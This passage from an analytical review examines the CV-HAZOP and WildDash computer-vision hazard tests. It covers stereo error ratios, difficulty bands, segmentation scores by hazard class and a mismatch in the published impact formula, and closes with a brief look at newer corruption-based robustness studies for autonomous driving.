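The results also don't show that each entry matters. The experts made 55, 80 and 101 annotations in the three datasets, and the authors averaged over all of them. An average ratio of 1.6 could mean that every hazard raises the error rate by 60 per cent, or that half of them more than double it and the other half have no effect. The calculation also adds up pixels, so a large white wall has more influence than a small lamp.

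The search found pictures of at most 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, so the experiment could not test at least 122 of them. These may be harder for algorithms than the tested ones, since published datasets rarely include spoiled pictures.

A higher error rate inside the outlines does not show that the catalogue is complete. Suppose the outlines cover 5 per cent of the pixels and have 1.6 times the average error rate. They then contain only 8 per cent of the errors. Some of the other 92 per cent will come from listed hazards that nobody marked, but others may come from situations missing from the catalogue. The paper does not separate the two. A team looking for gaps in the catalogue could start with the largest errors outside the outlines and try to match each one to an entry.

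### Sorting frames by difficulty

In their later stereo study, Zendel and colleagues scored entire frames from the five groups of datasets they had searched for examples of the 117 stereo entries. The abstract mentions nine algorithms, but the text lists only eight. Of these, five were methods from the first test or variants of them. One of the three new ones, MC-CNN, uses a neural network to compare patches.

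For each algorithm, the authors sorted the frames into five bands by the share of pixels whose disparity was off by more than 4 pixels.

| Band | Share of wrong pixels |
|---|---|
| A | Under 5% |
| B | 5% to under 10% |
| C | 10% to under 20% |
| D | 20% to under 50% |
| E | 50% or more |

They then compared the frames chosen as hazard examples with all the frames in the dataset. The hazard frames were generally over-represented in bands D and E and under-represented in A and B. The paper reports this trend for every algorithm in every dataset, with bar charts but no significance test.

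This second test has some advantages over the first. It covers more datasets, including computer-generated ones with complete ground truth, and at least two people had examined each dataset. It also includes a trained network, although the version used was trained on KITTI 2012, one of the datasets in the test.

However, scoring entire frames makes it harder to connect the errors with the hazard. A hazard of the minimum size covers 1/64 of the image, so an algorithm that gets every pixel of it wrong adds only 1.6 percentage points to the frame's error rate, too little to move a frame from band A to band D. The hazard frames in the upper bands must therefore have had much larger hazards or been difficult for other reasons as well.

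The analysts preferred frames with strong, extensive hazards and set disputed examples aside. This is sensible for building a test set, but it favours a clear result. The test shows that strong examples of the hazards tend to occur in difficult frames, but it doesn't show whether average examples do too.

Another experiment tested whether a few hazard frames could replace a large test set. It compared 13 hazard frames from Sintel, which has 1,064 frames from an animated film, with 13 random frames and the 13 easiest ones. The hazard frames separated the algorithms about as well as similar numbers of random frames, and also indicated possible reasons why an algorithm had failed.

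The paper's conclusion from this, that challenging cases are a "representative subset" of a dataset, is worded too strongly. A set of difficult frames may rank algorithms in the same order as the full set, but the algorithms will fail on it more often than in ordinary scenes. A tester could therefore use the hazard frames to compare two algorithms, but not to estimate how often either would fail in everyday use.

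### Scores for the WildDash classes

The third test covers segmentation of road scenes. Annotators had rated each WildDash image "none", "low" or "high" for ten classes of hazard, so Zendel and colleagues could score a network separately at each level.

They used the intersection over union, a standard measure for segmentation. Suppose a car covers 100 pixels and a network labels 100 pixels as car, but the two areas share only 60 pixels. Together the areas cover 140 pixels, so the score is 60 / 140, or 43 per cent. The overall score is the mean over all classes, such as road, car and person.

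Three networks with the same design, a dilated residual network, were trained on different images. The table shows their mean scores in per cent.

| Training images | Score on the dataset used for training | Score on the WildDash benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 2,975 images | 63.8 | 15.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, a similar number | 50.2 | 27.4 |
| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 images | 52.3 | 29.8 |

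Mapillary Vistas contains street images from around the world, while Cityscapes shows mostly German cities. Training on Mapillary Vistas instead of Cityscapes, with a similar number of images, nearly doubled the score on WildDash. Training on about six times as many Mapillary Vistas images added only 2.4 points. The drop from the first column of scores to the second comes from the unfamiliar countries, vehicles and cameras in WildDash as well as from its visual hazards.

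The paper breaks down scores by hazard class only for the third network. The values below come from the version that Zendel reprints, and the added last column gives the change from "none" to "high" as a percentage of the "none" score.

| Class | None | Low | High | Published impact | Change from none to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 | −47% |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 | −34% |
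| Hood | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 | −32% |
| Blur | 29.0 | 32.2 | 26.6 | 0.17 | −8% |
| Distortion | 31.4 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 0.15 | −15% |
| Windscreen | 31.8 | 28.5 | 27.8 | 0.12 | −13% |
| Variations | 29.0 | 30.7 | 27.9 | 0.09 | −4% |
| Coverage | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 | +6% |
| Occlusion | 26.4 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.05 | +15% |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 | −3% |

Overexposure, underexposure and a visible bonnet were clearly associated with lower scores. Five other hazard classes had smaller drops in score. For coverage and occlusion, the network scored higher on images rated "high" for the hazard than on images without it.

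The published impact score hides this. The formula printed in the paper is

impact = 1 − min(low, none) / max(low, high),

which gives zero for overexposure, the worst hazard in the table. The published values fit a different formula almost exactly:

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low).

For overexposure this gives 1 − 17.0 / 32.2 = 0.47, as published. But the second formula can never produce a negative number, so random variation between the subsets always looks like harm. Coverage, for example, has an impact of 0.08 even though the score rose from 31.0 to 32.8. The measure is best read alongside the three underlying scores.

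The smaller differences may well be chance. The benchmark has 141 ordinary images, so some "high" subsets must be small, and a rare class can shift the mean a lot. If the score covers 20 classes and the network recognises the only bus in a subset, the bus score may rise from 0 to 60 and lift the mean by 3 points, which is more than the whole 2.4-point drop for blur.

Hazards may also occur together with other difficulties. The same network scored 19.6 in tunnels and 31.3 in cities. Tunnels are dark, but they also have uniform walls and were rare in the training images, so some of the drop for underexposure may come from these other properties rather than the darkness. Comparing bright and dark images of the same type of road would help separate their effects.

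The three networks scored 7.2, 12.9 and 27.4 on WildDash's 15 negative test cases, such as an aquarium and an upside-down street. For these images, the benchmark accepts either "invalid" or any label that is still reasonable, such as "road" in the upside-down street. The third network's confidence was markedly lower on altered and irrelevant images. The WildDash paper suggests using this low confidence to suppress the network's output, so that it would report a failure instead of giving a wrong answer.

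### Newer models and the hazard labels

The six algorithms in the mask experiment date from 1998 to 2014, and none is a trained neural network. The segmentation networks date from 2018. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, and a ratio of 1.6 is a poor basis for predicting how a current system performs in glare. A blank wall still has nothing to match, but a trained network may have learned that walls are usually flat and may therefore fill in the distance correctly.

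Recent work on driving also tests models under fog, blur and poor light, but often creates these effects artificially. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) is an example. It studies models that process images together with text, and scores how dangerous a scene looks using descriptions such as "a cyclist in the lane" and "an empty intersection". In that paper, "hazard" means danger on the road, not a visual hazard in the CV-HAZOP sense.

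The study applies seven corruptions to driving images at evenly spaced strengths. For example, the motion-blur setting runs from 3 to 25, and the masks that simulate occlusion cover 5 to 60 per cent of the image. It records how much the danger score changes. This method has a control that the CV-HAZOP experiments lack, because the clean and the damaged image show the same scene. It also provides the steadily increasing difficulty that Zendel recommends. But it can test only effects that somebody has programmed, and a uniform layer of artificial fog is much simpler than headlamps reflected in a wet road.

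It is unconfirmed whether anyone has used the CV-HAZOP or WildDash hazard labels to test models from 2025 or 2026. The WildDash benchmark would be a good place to look for such results, since researchers can submit algorithms to be scored by hazard class. It had more than 2,100 registered users in April 2023.
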